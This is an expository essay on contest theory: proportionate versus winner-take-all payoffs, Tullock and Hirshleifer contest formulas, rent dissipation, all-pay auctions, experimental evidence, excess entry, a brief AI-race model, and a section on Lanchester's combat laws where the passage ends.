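# Proportionate and Winner-Take-All Contests: War, Commerce, Advertising, Intellectual Property and AI Development

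## What makes a payoff proportionate or winner-take-all

Contest theory is the branch of economics that studies rivals who spend resources to win something and cannot recover what they spend. Economists have used it to analyse lobbying, war, lawsuits, strikes, election campaigns, sport and patent races. All of these raise the question of how much a side gains from being somewhat stronger than its rival. A small lead brings a small gain in some activities and nearly the whole prize in others.

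Two rivals, Red and Blue, compete for the same prize. Red spends 60 and Blue spends 40. If the payoff is proportionate, Red receives 60% of the prize and Blue receives 40%. If it is winner-take-all, Red receives the whole prize because it spent more. Some activities fit each case, and a great many fall between the two.

*Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas 2007) treats war as a contest, a game in which each side spends resources on arms to raise its probability of winning. Any rivalry in which the losers don't recover what they spent is a contest too, whether the prize is a province, a contract, a seat or a market. A contest success function is the formula that turns the rivals' efforts into each one's chance of winning or share of the prize. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* define a side's payoff as the value of the prize times that chance or share,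 minus what the side spent. For now, suppose that Red has already spent 60 and Blue 40. If the prize is worth 200 and Red gets 60% of it, Red's payoff is 120 minus 60, or 60. The amounts they would choose to spend depend on the formula. A Nash equilibrium, called an equilibrium here, is a pair of spending levels from which neither side can gain by changing its own spending alone.

### The ratio formula

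The formula that economists use most comes from Gordon Tullock, who proposed it in 1980 to study rent-seeking, the pursuit of privileges such as licences and tariffs by lobbying for them. Write C1 and C2 for the two efforts and p1 for what Red gets. Then

p1 = C1^m / (C1^m + C2^m)

Each side's share is its effort raised to the power m, divided by the sum of both sides' efforts raised to that power. It follows that p1/p2 = (C1/C2)^m, so only the ratio of the efforts matters. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest. Hirshleifer called it the "mass effect parameter" in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) and the decisiveness parameter in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000), where he counted it among the crucial determinants of who gets what in combat, redistributive politics, strikes, litigation and crime.

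When m = 3, Red's 60 against Blue's 40 gives 216,000 divided by 280,000, or 77%. Other values of m or a closer race give very different answers.

| Decisiveness (m) | Red gets, at 60 against 40 | Red gets, at 51 against 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 60% | 51% |
| 3 | 77% | 53% |
| 10 | 98% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 98% |
| no upper limit | 100% | 100% |

A payoff is proportionate when m = 1, meaning that each side's share of the prize equals its share of total effort. When m is below 1, the weaker side gets more than its share of effort. Blue, for example, supplies 40% of the effort and takes 45% of the prize. When m is above 1, the stronger side gets more than its share. A strictly winner-take-all payoff, where the leader gets everything however small its lead, occurs only in the limit as m goes to infinity.

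A lopsided result can come from a high m and a modest lead, or from a modest m and a huge lead. With m = 10, a contest looks winner-take-all when Red has a 60–40 advantage over Blue, because Red wins 98 times in 100, but at 51–49 Red wins only 60 times in 100. With m = 1, a side that outspends its rival by 49 to 1 also takes 98%. An observer who sees one side win almost everything therefore learns little about the contest without also knowing how far ahead that side was.

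The exponent m also determines whether each added unit of effort gains a side more or less than the one before. Hirshleifer shows that returns diminish from the start when m is below 1, and the same holds at m = 1. Above 1, returns increase at first and then diminish. If m is 3 and Blue's effort is fixed at 100, each unit Red adds gains more than the last until Red's effort reaches about 79, which wins it a third of the prize. After that, each unit gains less. A side that is far behind in a decisive contest therefore gets almost nothing for a small effort, and has to come close to its rival's effort before it wins a substantial share.

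With more than two rivals, each one's share is its own effort raised to the power m, divided by the sum of all the rivals' efforts, each raised to the same power. Suppose one rival spends 30 and seven others spend 10 each. The big spender gets 30% at m = 1 and 79% at m = 3. Under this formula, the odds between any two rivals depend only on their own efforts, whatever a third party does. That may or may not suit the case at hand.

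Two sides that spend the same amount can also have different chances of winning. A defender behind a wall, for example, gets more from each soldier than the attacker does. Economists represent this by multiplying one side's term by a constant. If each unit of Blue's effort is as effective as one and a half of Red's, then at m = 1 Blue's 40 counts as 60 and equals Red's 60. The payoff is still proportionate, but to effective effort rather than money. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe a version that allows a draw, by adding a fixed number to the denominator so that the two sides' chances of winning no longer add up to one.

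### The difference formula

Hirshleifer's main complaint about the ratio formula was that a side which spends nothing must lose everything, even to an opponent that spends a penny. Countries do sometimes surrender without a fight, and they do not usually expect to lose everything by it, since a conqueror has to go to some trouble to find and carry off all the spoils. He proposed an alternative in which the outcome depends on the difference between the efforts:

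p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(k(C2 − C1)))

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and k plays the same role as m in the ratio formula. Statisticians call the resulting S-shaped curve the logistic. With k = 0.04, a value Hirshleifer uses in his examples, Red gets 69% if it spends 60 and Blue spends 40. If Blue spends nothing against Red's 60, it still gets 8%.

In one of his worked examples, Red values the prize at 400 and Blue values it at only 100. In equilibrium, Red spends about 66 and Blue spends nothing, since each choice is the best reply to the other. Red gets 93.3% of the prize and Blue gets 6.7%. Under the ratio formula, there is no equilibrium in which only one side spends, and peace, where neither side spends, is not an equilibrium either. If both sides spent nothing, either could go from half the prize to all of it by spending the smallest possible amount.

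The two formulas also differ in where extra effort adds most. Under the difference formula, returns to effort increase until the sides are equal. With Blue again at 100 and k = 0.04, Red's share rises by about 8 percentage points when Red goes from 70 to 80, 10 when it goes from 90 to 100, and 8 when it goes from 120 to 130. Under the ratio formula, a side's share rises fastest earlier, while it is still behind. Hirshleifer thought the difference formula closer to military experience, in which a side gains enormously when its force goes from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger.

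The two formulas disagree more about scale. When Red and its rival are matched at 6 against 4, 60 against 40 and 600 against 400, the ratio formula at m = 1 gives Red 60% each time, while the difference formula at k = 0.04 gives Red 52%, 69% and 99.97%. If differences are what count, then whether an activity is winner-take-all depends on the size of the rivals. With the same rules and proportions, the contest is nearly even when they are small and nearly winner-take-all when they are large. This suggests a practical test, which is to double both sides' budgets. The ratio formula is the better description if the split stays the same, and the difference formula is better if the split moves further toward the leader.

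Hirshleifer expected the ratio formula to fit clashes in near-ideal conditions, on an open battlefield with full information and weapons that stay effective. He expected the difference formula to fit where there are refuges, information is poor, and victors get tired or distracted. The formulas are more alike than they look, because one becomes the other if you measure effort by its logarithm, as Jia and Skaperdas (2011) point out in *Technologies of Conflict*. The choice between them depends on whether a lead counts by its percentage or by its absolute size.

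### Luck

A side that spends 60 can lose to a side that spends 40 because, in Jia and Skaperdas's explanation, performance depends on luck as well as effort. Suppose that each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random number, and that the side with the better performance wins the whole prize. If the random numbers follow one particular distribution (the inverse exponential), each side's chance of winning is exactly the ratio formula, and a higher m means that luck matters less. As m falls towards zero, the contest becomes a pure lottery in which effort is irrelevant. As m rises without limit, the bigger effort wins for certain and the contest becomes an all-pay auction, where the highest bidder takes the prize and every bidder pays. Hirshleifer places Frederick Lanchester's equations of combat at this same limit, since in them the larger force always wins. If luck is added to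 effort instead of multiplying it, and follows a different distribution, the result is the difference formula.

*Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020) reports laboratory contests under this rule, with performance equal to effort times luck and the whole prize going to the best performer. The luck factor ranged evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 in one version and from 0 to 2 in another. If Red and Blue competed under these conditions with efforts of 60 and 40, Red would win 81% of the time with the narrower range and 67% with the wider one, which is not far from the 60% of a proportionate payoff. Without luck, Red would win every time. At 51 against 49, Red's chances would be 54% with the narrower range and 52% with the wider one. The best performer takes the whole prize in every case, so for given efforts, only the amount of luck changes Red's chances.

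So a single winner can take the whole prize at almost any value of m. People who call an activity winner-take-all because it has a single winner are describing how the prize is awarded, which doesn't show how much a lead helps.

Fu and Lu offer another interpretation of the exponent, reported by Jia and Skaperdas, in which each contestant makes a number of independent attempts and enters only the best one. If Red makes 60 attempts and Blue makes 40, and every attempt is equally likely to be the best of the hundred, Red wins with probability 60%. Decisiveness, m, equals 1 when attempts increase in proportion to spending, and exceeds 1 when doubling the budget more than doubles the number of attempts.

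The value of m in real activities is mostly unknown. Jia and Skaperdas discuss the obstacles to estimating it for war, several of which apply elsewhere. Much of what goes into a fight, such as morale, is hard to measure. Effort also responds to the result as well as causing it, because a side that is clearly winning may ease off and a side that is clearly losing may give up. This biases any estimate that treats effort only as a cause. The rival formulas also fit most data about equally well. Jia was able to distinguish them using results from professional basketball, where a close variant of the difference formula, in which luck follows a bell curve, fitted the results better than either formula above. The values of m in the table are therefore best read as a scale for comparing activities. One can often tell that m is well above or well below 1, but an estimate as precise as 2.3 should be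 treated with suspicion.

### Shares and chances

Hirshleifer noted that p can be either a share of a divisible prize, such as the fraction of customers who buy from Red, or the probability of winning a prize that cannot be divided. The formula is the same in both cases, but the outcome for Blue is very different. With m = 1 and a prize of 100, Blue's 40% gives it a certain 40 if the prize is shared, but leaves it a 60% chance of getting nothing if one side wins the whole prize.

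Cason and colleagues built one formula that covers three kinds of contest. When the exponent is infinite, the best performer takes the prize. When it is 1, the contest is either a lottery or a proportional division, depending only on whether p is read as a chance of winning the prize or a share of it. The lottery and the division have the same equilibrium for players who care only about their average winnings. In laboratory experiments, however, people put more effort into the lottery and received lower and more unequal payoffs.

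Cason and colleagues also call the lottery a "winner-take-all" contest, and in everyday speech it is one, because one player gets everything. It doesn't meet the stricter definition used here, because the player with the most tickets often loses. Each draw is all-or-nothing, but the payoff is proportionate on average, and Blue's total is likely to be closer to that average when the prize is split over more draws. If Blue has a 40% chance of beating Red to a single contract worth 100, it ends with 100 or nothing. If they compete for a hundred contracts worth 1 each, with the same odds and each awarded independently, Blue will usually end with between 30 and 50. A large firm that bids every week can therefore tolerate all-or-nothing awards, but a country that fights one war for its existence has no other contests in which to make up for a loss.

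Where p is a share, luck may play no part. If 60% of shoppers choose Red's brand, the exponent m describes how shoppers respond to what the sellers do. A high m means that a slightly better or better-known product draws most of them. The causes of decisiveness differ between activities, although m represents it in all of them.

### What the loser keeps

Decisiveness affects who wins, but it doesn't determine how bad it is to lose. A sprinter who is a tenth of a second faster than the field will win nearly every race, so m is high, but the silver medal may be worth almost as much as the gold or almost nothing. In a raffle for a car, each person's chance of winning is proportional to the number of tickets they hold, but only one person gets the car.

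*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, models two states racing to build artificial superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all economically relevant work). It measures how much more the winner gets than the loser with a number called the winner's advantage, W. A state that wins safely gets 1 and a state that loses safely gets 1 − W, so the loser does as well as the winner when W = 0 and gets nothing when W = 1. According to the preprint, W depends on how hostile the two states are, how far the technology's benefits spill over to the loser, and how quickly victory turns into a military advantage. A logistic curve separately sets the probability that the more capable state wins. As the uncertainty in that curve shrinks towards zero, even the smallest lead in capability makes victory certain. Because this probability is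 separate from W, a small lead can almost guarantee victory even in a race where losing does little harm, and losing can be ruinous even when the winner is decided mostly by luck.

The gap between the rivals' expected payoffs depends on both m and W. Ignoring what each side spends and any risk of disaster, a side that wins with probability p can expect p + (1 − p)(1 − W). Red's expected payoff therefore exceeds Blue's by W × (2p − 1), where p is Red's chance of winning. With Red at 60 and Blue at 40, m = 10 and W = 1 give a gap of 0.97 of the prize, so Red can expect nearly all of it and Blue almost nothing. If W falls to 0.1 while m stays at 10, the gap falls to 0.10. A raffle for the whole prize, with m = 1 and W = 1, has a gap of 0.20. This is twice the gap in the far more decisive contest with W = 0.1, because the loser of that contest still gets 90% of the prize.

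The loser receives 1 − W here without reducing the winner's payoff, as when two firms race to write a technical standard that both will then use. In Hirshleifer's example, by contrast, the prize is fixed, so the 6.7% that Blue keeps by submitting leaves Red with that much less.

### Winning now and winning later

The discussion so far covers a single round, but in many rivalries, what a side wins in one round makes it stronger in the next. A conquered province supplies soldiers, and profits pay for research. This feedback can turn a mild contest into one with a single survivor.

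Suppose Red starts one and a half times as strong as Blue, and each side's share in one round becomes its strength in the next. After the first round, the ratio of Red's share to Blue's is 1.5 to the power m. That is also the ratio of their strengths in the second round, which raises it to the power m again.

With m = 1, Red keeps its lead of 1.5 to 1 indefinitely. When m is below 1, the lead shrinks each round. With m = 0.5, for example, it falls to 1.22 after one round, 1.11 after two and 1.05 after three, when the rivals are nearly equal. When m is above 1, the lead grows. With m = 1.5, it rises to 1.8, then 2.5, then 3.9, and after five rounds Red is more than twenty times as strong as Blue.

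A value of 1.5 is not very decisive by the standards of the table above. In a single round, a lead of 51 to 49 gives Red just 51.5%, so the contest does not look winner-take-all. After ten rounds of feedback, however, the same lead has grown to ten to one. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) reached a related conclusion about rivals who have no government over them and divide their resources between production and fighting. This anarchy lasts only if decisiveness is low enough, meaning the returns to fighting diminish strongly, and incomes stay above what the rivals need to survive.

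The example leaves out chance, but mathematicians have studied a version that includes it. Customers arrive one at a time, and each picks a product with probability proportional to the product's current number of customers raised to a fixed exponent. *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* (Oliveira, 2018) summarizes the known results. When the exponent is above 1, one product eventually gets every new customer. When it is exactly 1, the shares settle at values determined by chance. When it is below 1, the shares even out. The threshold is the same as in the invented example, but here customers accumulate instead of being divided afresh each round, and the winning product need not be the one that started ahead.

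An early lead in this process is not very safe while the market is small. In a large market, even a modest lead will probably last, because the lead needed grows only with the square root of the number of customers. With 10,000 customers, it is on the order of a hundred. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) shows that with an exponent above 1, a product holding more than half of a large market will most likely keep its lead.

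The results below the threshold show that a long lead isn't proof of strong feedback. With an exponent between one half and 1, one product eventually takes the lead for good, even though its percentage advantage shrinks towards zero. At one half or lower, the lead always changes hands eventually, but Oliveira shows that this can take a very long time when both products start with many customers. A firm that has led its market for thirty years may owe this to strong feedback, or it may have started far ahead in a market where catching up is slow. The two cases differ in whether the leader's share is growing.

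*A Study of the Probability Distribution of the Balls in Bins Process* (2023) notes that real monopolies also tend to be weaker than those in the model, and that there is often more than one very large player. This may be partly because success seldom turns into strength at the full rate. Conquered provinces rebel, rivals copy a successful product, and weaker powers band together against a strong one. The invented example can allow for this if a share ratio of r gives a strength ratio of r to the power b, with b between 0 and 1. The dividing line between leads that grow and leads that shrink is then m × b = 1. If m = 3 and b = 0.25, Red wins 77% of the first round from a starting lead of 1.5 to 1, but begins the second round only 1.36 times as strong as Blue.

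## What each kind of payoff does to spending, entry and risk-taking

In the earlier example, Red spent 60 and Blue spent 40 on a prize worth 200, but neither would choose to stay at that level. If the payoff is proportionate (m = 1), one more unit of spending gains Blue about 1.2 units of prize but gains Red only about 0.8. Blue should therefore spend more and Red should spend less. They settle at 50 each, where an extra unit of spending gains exactly one unit of prize, and each side is left with 50 after subtracting its spending.

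### Equal rivals

The same reasoning works for any number of equal rivals. Suppose that n of them compete for a prize worth V, and that all but one spend y. If the remaining rival spends x, its payoff is

V × x^m / (x^m + (n − 1)y^m) − x

It should go on spending until the last unit brings in exactly one unit of expected prize. Since the rivals are identical, look for an equilibrium in which x = y. The condition then becomes m(n − 1)V / (n²x) = 1, so each rival spends

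x = m(n − 1)V / n²

Together they spend m(n − 1)V/n. Dissipation is the part of the prize's value that rivals use up in this way. When m = 1, two rivals each spend a quarter of the prize's value, so they dissipate half of it.

| Number of rivals | Share of prize spent in total, m = 0.5 | Share of prize spent in total, m = 1 | Highest m at which the formula holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 2 |
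| 5 | 40% | 80% | 1.25 |
| 10 | 45% | 90% | 1.11 |
| 100 | 49.5% | 99% | 1.01 |

Each rival spends less when there are more rivals (at m = 1, 25% of the prize with two rivals and 9% with ten), but total spending rises. Whether this spending is wasteful depends on what it produces. Two firms lobbying for the same import licence produce little of use to anyone else, but when two salespeople compete for a bonus, their employer gets the extra sales.

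V is what a rival gains by winning rather than losing, which may be much less than the full value of the prize. If the winner's advantage is W, so that the loser keeps a fraction 1 − W of the full value, two rivals at m = 1 each spend W/4 of the full value. When W is 0.1, each spends 2.5% of it.

The formula stops working when m is above n/(n − 1), because each rival's payoff would then be negative. With two rivals and m = 3, for example, the formula has each side spending 75% of the prize for an even chance of winning it, so either would do better to spend nothing. But if Blue dropped out, Red would cut its spending to almost nothing and Blue would then want to return, so no pair of fixed amounts is stable.

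Tullock and others took the resulting total of 150% as a sign that rivals might spend more than the prize is worth. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) showed in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* that this was a mistake. When the exponent m (R in their title) is above 2, two equal rivals have an equilibrium in which both choose their spending at random and their combined spending averages no more than the prize. If they can spend any amount, not just whole dollars, that average equals the prize.

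For two equal rivals, then, dissipation rises with m until it reaches 100% at m = 2, and stays there at higher values. At m = 2, a side that spends 51 against 49 wins only 52% of the time, so the rivals can together spend the full value of the prize even when a small lead gives little advantage.

### When the highest bidder always wins

The reason rivals have to be unpredictable is easier to see in an all-pay auction, where m has no upper limit. Suppose Red and Blue both value the prize at 100. If Blue knew that Red would bid 30, Blue would bid 31, and Red would then prefer 32. The bids would climb until one side did better by bidding nothing, and the other could then win with a bid of 1.

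Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, found all the equilibria of this game. With two equal rivals there is only one, in which each side picks a bid at random and every amount from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A bid of 30 then wins 30% of the time, so it brings in 30 on average, the same as the amount bid. Every other bid in the range also breaks even, so neither side has a reason to prefer one. Each side bids 50 on average, so their combined spending averages 100. With three or more equal rivals there are many equilibria, but in all of them the total of the bids equals the value of the prize on average, and nobody expects a profit.

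In any single contest, the total may be well above or below this average. According to *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* (Baye, de Vries and Kovenock, 1999), two rivals together spend more than the prize is worth in half of contests, and a very large number of rivals do so in 44%. So if two companies spend a total of 130 million fighting over a contract worth 100 million, neither has necessarily miscalculated.

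### Unequal rivals

Now suppose the prize is still worth 100 to Red but only 50 to Blue. Blue will never bid more than 50, so Red has no reason to either. In equilibrium, Red's bid is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 50, and averages 25. Blue bids nothing half the time and otherwise bids the same way as Red, so its average bid is 12.5.

Red wins 75% of the time and expects to gain 75 − 25 = 50. Blue wins 25% of the time, which is worth 12.5 to it, but it also spends 12.5, so it expects to gain nothing. Blue's lower value can also represent lower ability. The efforts would be the same if both sides valued the prize at 100 but Blue had to spend twice as much for the same effort.

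Total spending here is 37.5, compared with 50 if both sides valued the prize at 50. Making the prize more valuable to Red lowers the total because Blue now gives up half the time and Red can win without bidding higher than before. Economists call this effect discouragement, and it means that spending is higher when a contest is close than when one side has a clear lead.

The effect is much weaker when the payoff is proportionate. At m = 1, two rivals who both value the prize at 50 spend 12.5 each. If Red's value rises to 100, Red spends 22.2 and Blue 11.1 in equilibrium. Blue spends slightly less, but total spending rises from 25 to 33.3. Blue keeps trying because a small effort still gives it a reasonable chance.

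| Value to Red and to Blue | Average total spending, all-pay auction | Total spending, proportionate payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 100 and 50 | 37.5 | 33.3 |
| 100 and 20 | 12 | 16.7 |

These results assume that the prize has the same value however hard the rivals compete. In *Asymmetric all-pay auctions with spillovers*, Betto and Thomas (2024) studied contests where competition changes that value. For example, when two lobbyists give money to the same candidate, both gifts make the candidate more likely to win office and be able to return the favour. In such contests, a side that has higher costs and values the prize less sometimes earns more than its rival. A subsidy that lowers the weaker side's costs can even leave it worse off. Discouragement therefore predicts outcomes less reliably when competition creates or destroys part of the prize.

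### What people do in the laboratory

Real players often spend more than the theory predicts. In an experiment published in 1989, Millner and Pratt had pairs of people compete for a prize worth $8. At m = 1, the theory predicts that each player will spend $2. Players spent $2.24 on average, so the average pair spent 56% of the prize's value rather than 50%. Millner and Pratt's later work suggested that players' dislike of risk could explain the difference.

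The same experiment included a version with m = 3, where players spent $3.34 each, or 84% of the prize per pair, up from 56% in the less decisive version. In equilibrium, players bid randomly and each pair spends at most 100% of the prize on average, and Baye and colleagues judged the results consistent with this in their 1994 paper. Millner and Pratt had compared the results with the 150% that the formula gives, which made players seem to spend far too little, but Baye and colleagues pointed out that 150% is not an equilibrium.

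Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, re-examined pooled data from 30 Tullock contests. Earlier analyses of these data had found that overspending increases with the number of contestants and is highest when players have a moderate amount of money to bid with. In all-pay auctions, overspending is common among three or more players but less consistent between two.

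Most predictions about the direction of change do hold up. Sheremeta reviewed the experiments in 2018 and found support for the predictions that a larger prize draws more effort (the incentive effect) and that weaker players become discouraged. The theory therefore predicts whether a rule change will raise or lower spending better than it predicts how much people will spend. The stakes in experiments such as Millner and Pratt's were a few dollars, so the size of the overspending there is weak evidence of how governments or large firms behave.

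### One prize or proportional shares

An organiser who wants contestants to work hard can give everything to the best performer, as in an all-pay auction, or reward each in proportion to performance. In the table above, the all-pay auction draws more effort when the prize is worth more than about 41% as much to the weaker side as to the stronger. Below that level, the proportionate payoff draws more.

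Dubey and Sahi (2009), in *The Allocation of a Prize*, found a similar pattern among workers whose output depends partly on luck and whose employer cannot see how hard they try. They compared a prize for the highest output with a lottery that gives each worker tickets in proportion to output. If one worker is much more able, a single prize gives the weaker one little reason to try, so the stronger one can relax too. With the lottery, the weaker worker gains something from every extra unit of output and keeps the stronger one working. If the two are evenly matched, a worker who slackens loses far more under the single prize, so both work harder for it.

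In an example that shows where the balance shifts, Dubey and Sahi ask how large a prize is needed to make two workers both work instead of shirking. A shirker's output is a random amount between 0 and e. Working adds 2 to that amount for the weaker worker and 3 for the stronger one.

When e is below 1, the weaker worker can't beat a hard-working rival even with the best of luck, so no single prize is large enough to get both to work, but a proportional prize can be. The proportional prize remains the cheaper way to do this until e reaches about 2.8. Above that, luck matters so much that the workers are nearly equals, and the single prize is slightly cheaper. The proportional prize will therefore draw more output on average if the workers' abilities vary a great deal and the employer doesn't know how evenly matched they will be.

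*Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) is more favourable to the single prize, but it covers a different case. Its contestants are all equally able, and it compares a single prize with prizes by rank, such as 60% for first place, 40% for second and nothing for third, rather than with rewards in proportion to output. Each contestant chooses how hard to work and how risky an approach to take, as when engineers choose between a proven design and an experimental one. The paper's example is the Rainhill Trials of 1829, a competition to find the best locomotive for the Liverpool and Manchester railway. One entry relied on a horse. Another, the *Novelty*, was an untried design that could have been extremely powerful or failed completely. The winner was the *Rocket*, a steam locomotive that combined several recent innovations.

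When contestants can't choose how much risk to take, a single prize can raise or lower their average effort, depending on how costs rise with effort. A single prize makes them sometimes try very hard and sometimes hardly try. In equilibrium, they spend all their expected winnings on effort however the organiser divides the prize, so the average cost of their effort is fixed. Average effort therefore falls if each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, because varying effort then costs more than keeping it steady at the same average, and rises if each extra unit costs less.

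Contestants who can choose their risk can also reach extreme results by working steadily and gambling on a risky design. Kim and colleagues show that, for a wide range of cost curves, a single prize then draws at least as much effort as any other division of the prize by rank. When each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, the single prize only matches the others, and if taking risks is also costly, it draws less effort than any of them. Even when a single prize draws more effort, an organiser who needs dependable results may not want it, because output varies more between contestants.

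### Gambling from behind

When only first place wins anything, a contestant who is behind has a reason to gamble. Suppose Red's product is certain to score 100. Blue can make a safe product that scores 60, or a risky one that is equally likely to score 120 or 0. The average score is 60 either way. If the higher scorer takes everything, Blue is certain to lose with the safe product but has a 50% chance of winning with the risky one. Blue should prefer even a one-in-ten chance of scoring 120, and 0 otherwise, to the safe product, although its average score would then be only 12.

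If Blue's share of the prize equals its share of the total score, the safe product earns 37.5% and the coin toss earns 27% on average. Blue should play safe, because it would lose more by falling from 60 to zero than it would gain by rising from 60 to 120. At m = 3, gambling is better again, earning 32% on average compared with 18% for the safe product. When m is above 1, returns increase at first, so a side that is far behind gains more from a big success than it loses from a complete failure.

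Red, by contrast, is already winning, so a gamble with the same average score can only put its lead at risk. Near the end of an ice hockey match, for example, a team that is one goal down replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, since losing by two goals is usually no worse than losing by one, while the team in front keeps its goalkeeper. The losing side has less incentive to gamble if a heavy defeat is worse than a narrow one. A government that expects to survive a narrow defeat but not a complete one has a reason to avoid risk even when it is losing.

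### Too many entrants

The number of rivals has been fixed so far, but a valuable prize attracts more of them. When entry is easy, even a proportionate payoff can lead rivals to spend as much as the whole prize is worth. Suppose that anyone can pay 10,000 to join a contest for 1,000,000 and then decide how much to spend on winning. At m = 1, each of n equal rivals is left with V/n² after this spending, so people keep joining until there are ten and each is left with the 10,000 it paid to enter. Together they spend 900,000 on competing and 100,000 on entry.

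An all-pay auction can instead discourage entry. A newcomer no stronger than the existing firm expects to gain nothing from the contest, so it won't pay even a small fee to join. The threat of an expensive contest can therefore protect the existing firm.

In *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995), Robert Frank and Philip Cook examined markets in which a few top performers earn most of the money. Many people who try to become singers, athletes or novelists give up an ordinary career to do it. Frank and Cook argued that large top prizes attract too many of them, because each entrant considers their own chance of winning and ignores how their entry reduces everyone else's. People also tend to overestimate their chances, which makes the crowding worse.

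Suppose a record company offers one contract worth 1,000,000, and each singer who competes for it gives up 50,000 in other earnings. If all have the same chance of winning, singers will enter until there are twenty. Together they give up 1,000,000, as much as the contract is worth. If they all believe their chances are twice as good as they are, forty will enter and give up 2,000,000 between them.

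Defenders of contests usually reply that contests find talent and that contestants produce useful things along the way. Both can be true, but how many entrants these benefits justify depends on the numbers. Suppose that singers' talent is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that nobody knows their own in advance, and that the public would value a perfect singer at 1,000,000 and lesser ones in proportion. The best of four singers then has an average talent of 0.8. The best of nineteen averages 0.950 and the best of twenty averages 0.952, so the twentieth singer adds about 2,400 in value and gives up 50,000. Only the first four singers add at least as much value as they give up.

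If the public would value a perfect singer at 25,000,000 while the contract still paid 1,000,000, 21 singers would be worth having, one more than would enter. Excess entry is therefore most likely where winners collect nearly all the value they create, and least likely where most of it goes to other people. What the losers produce matters too. A failed research project may leave results that others can use, while a failed lobbying campaign probably leaves nothing.

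Contests may also be worse at finding talent than they are in this example, which leaves out risk-taking. Fang and Noe (2018) show in *Less competition, more meritocracy?* that contestants take more risks when competition is tougher, which makes ability a poorer predictor of who wins. An employer can therefore choose more accurately by setting a lower bar for promotion or considering fewer candidates.

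## War: battles, settlements and conquest

Battles are usually winner-take-all, since one army holds the field at the end and the other has fled or surrendered. Most wars are less so, because they contain many battles and end in a settlement that leaves the loser with something. Over generations, a series of wars can determine how many states survive in a region, so an advantage that has little effect in one battle may have a large effect over a century.

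### Lanchester's two laws

During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published two mathematical models of combat. His linear law describes hand-to-hand fighting, where a soldier can fight only one opponent at a time. If the soldiers are equally good, each duel is equally likely to kill either man, so the two armies lose men at the same rate. When 1,000 soldiers fight 800 to the finish, both sides lose 800 and the larger one has 200 left.

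His square law describes soldiers with guns, several of whom can aim at the same target. Each army's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. Let R and B be the numbers of Red and Blue soldiers still fighting. Each Red soldier puts α Blue soldiers out of action per hour, and each Blue soldier puts β Red soldiers out of action. The numbers then change at the rates

dR/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αR

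Dividing one equation by the other and rearranging gives αR dR = βB dB. Integrating both sides shows that, throughout the battle,

αR² − βB² = constant

If the soldiers are equally good, α = β, and R² − B² stays at 1,000,000 − 640,000 = 360,000 throughout the battle. Red therefore has 600 survivors when Blue has nobody left. Red loses only 400 men while killing 800, because its extra guns reduce Blue's fire early on.

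*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) explains that the linear law also covers artillery fired blindly into an area. A shell is more likely to hit someone when more soldiers are in the area, so each side's losses depend on the sizes of both armies: dR/dt = −βRB and dB/dt = −αRB. The quantity αR − βB therefore stays constant, and Red again has 200 survivors.

Skill matters less, relative to numbers, under the square law than under the linear law. An army whose soldiers are a quarter as effective as the enemy's needs four times as many of them under the linear law, but only twice as many under the square law. In one of MacKay's examples, Red has 1,000 soldiers and Blue has 500, but each Blue soldier is three times as effective. Under the square law, Red wins with 500 soldiers left. If Blue can instead fight the two halves of Red's army one after the other, Blue wins with 289 left.

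Hirshleifer saw Lanchester's model as infinitely decisive (m is infinite), which means that 801 soldiers who fight to the finish always beat 800 equally good ones, but the victory may not be worth much. The larger force would have 40 survivors under the square law and one under the linear law. Knowing that m is infinite is therefore enough to predict who wins, but not how strong the winner will be in the next battle.

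Real armies rarely fight to the last soldier. Jia and Skaperdas mention that military experts commonly believe an army generally can't go on fighting once it has lost more than half its men. If Red starts with 1,000 soldiers and Blue's 800 retreat after losing 400, Red has 721 left under the square law and 600 under the linear law. Red began with 1.25 soldiers for each of Blue's, and would begin the next battle with 1.8 or 1.5. Winning one battle therefore improves Red's odds in the next under either law, unless Blue can find replacements faster.

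### How well the laws fit real battles

*A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (Engel 1954) is the best-known test of the square law. Engel applied the law to the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945, when the United States landed about 73,000 troops on an island defended by 21,500 Japanese soldiers. He plotted the number of American troops still in action each day alongside the number the law predicted, and judged by eye that the two curves matched.

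Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima*, measured how well each formula fit the battle data using R², which equals 1 for a perfect fit. Engel's version of the square law scored 0.994. The linear law scored 0.903, and a "logarithmic" law, in which an army's losses depend only on its own size, scored 0.941. Many formulas between these laws also scored above 0.99.

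This is weaker support for the square law than it seems. Nobody has daily figures for the Japanese side, so Engel and Stymfal were fitting one smooth curve with two adjustable loss rates. The fitted rates also imply that each Japanese soldier caused about five times as many casualties a day as each American under the square law, whereas the two sides lost men at nearly the same rate under the linear law. When Stymfal estimated the American loss rate separately for each day, it varied a great deal and tended to fall, although it is constant in Lanchester's equations.

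Researchers have daily figures for both sides in two other battles of the Second World War: the Ardennes, where Germany attacked in the winter of 1944, and Kursk, the tank battle of 1943. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that none of the three laws fits either battle particularly well or consistently does better than the others. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) had already rejected the linear and square laws for the Ardennes. According to Stymfal, Fricker's best-fitting equation made an army's losses depend on its own numbers and not on the enemy's.

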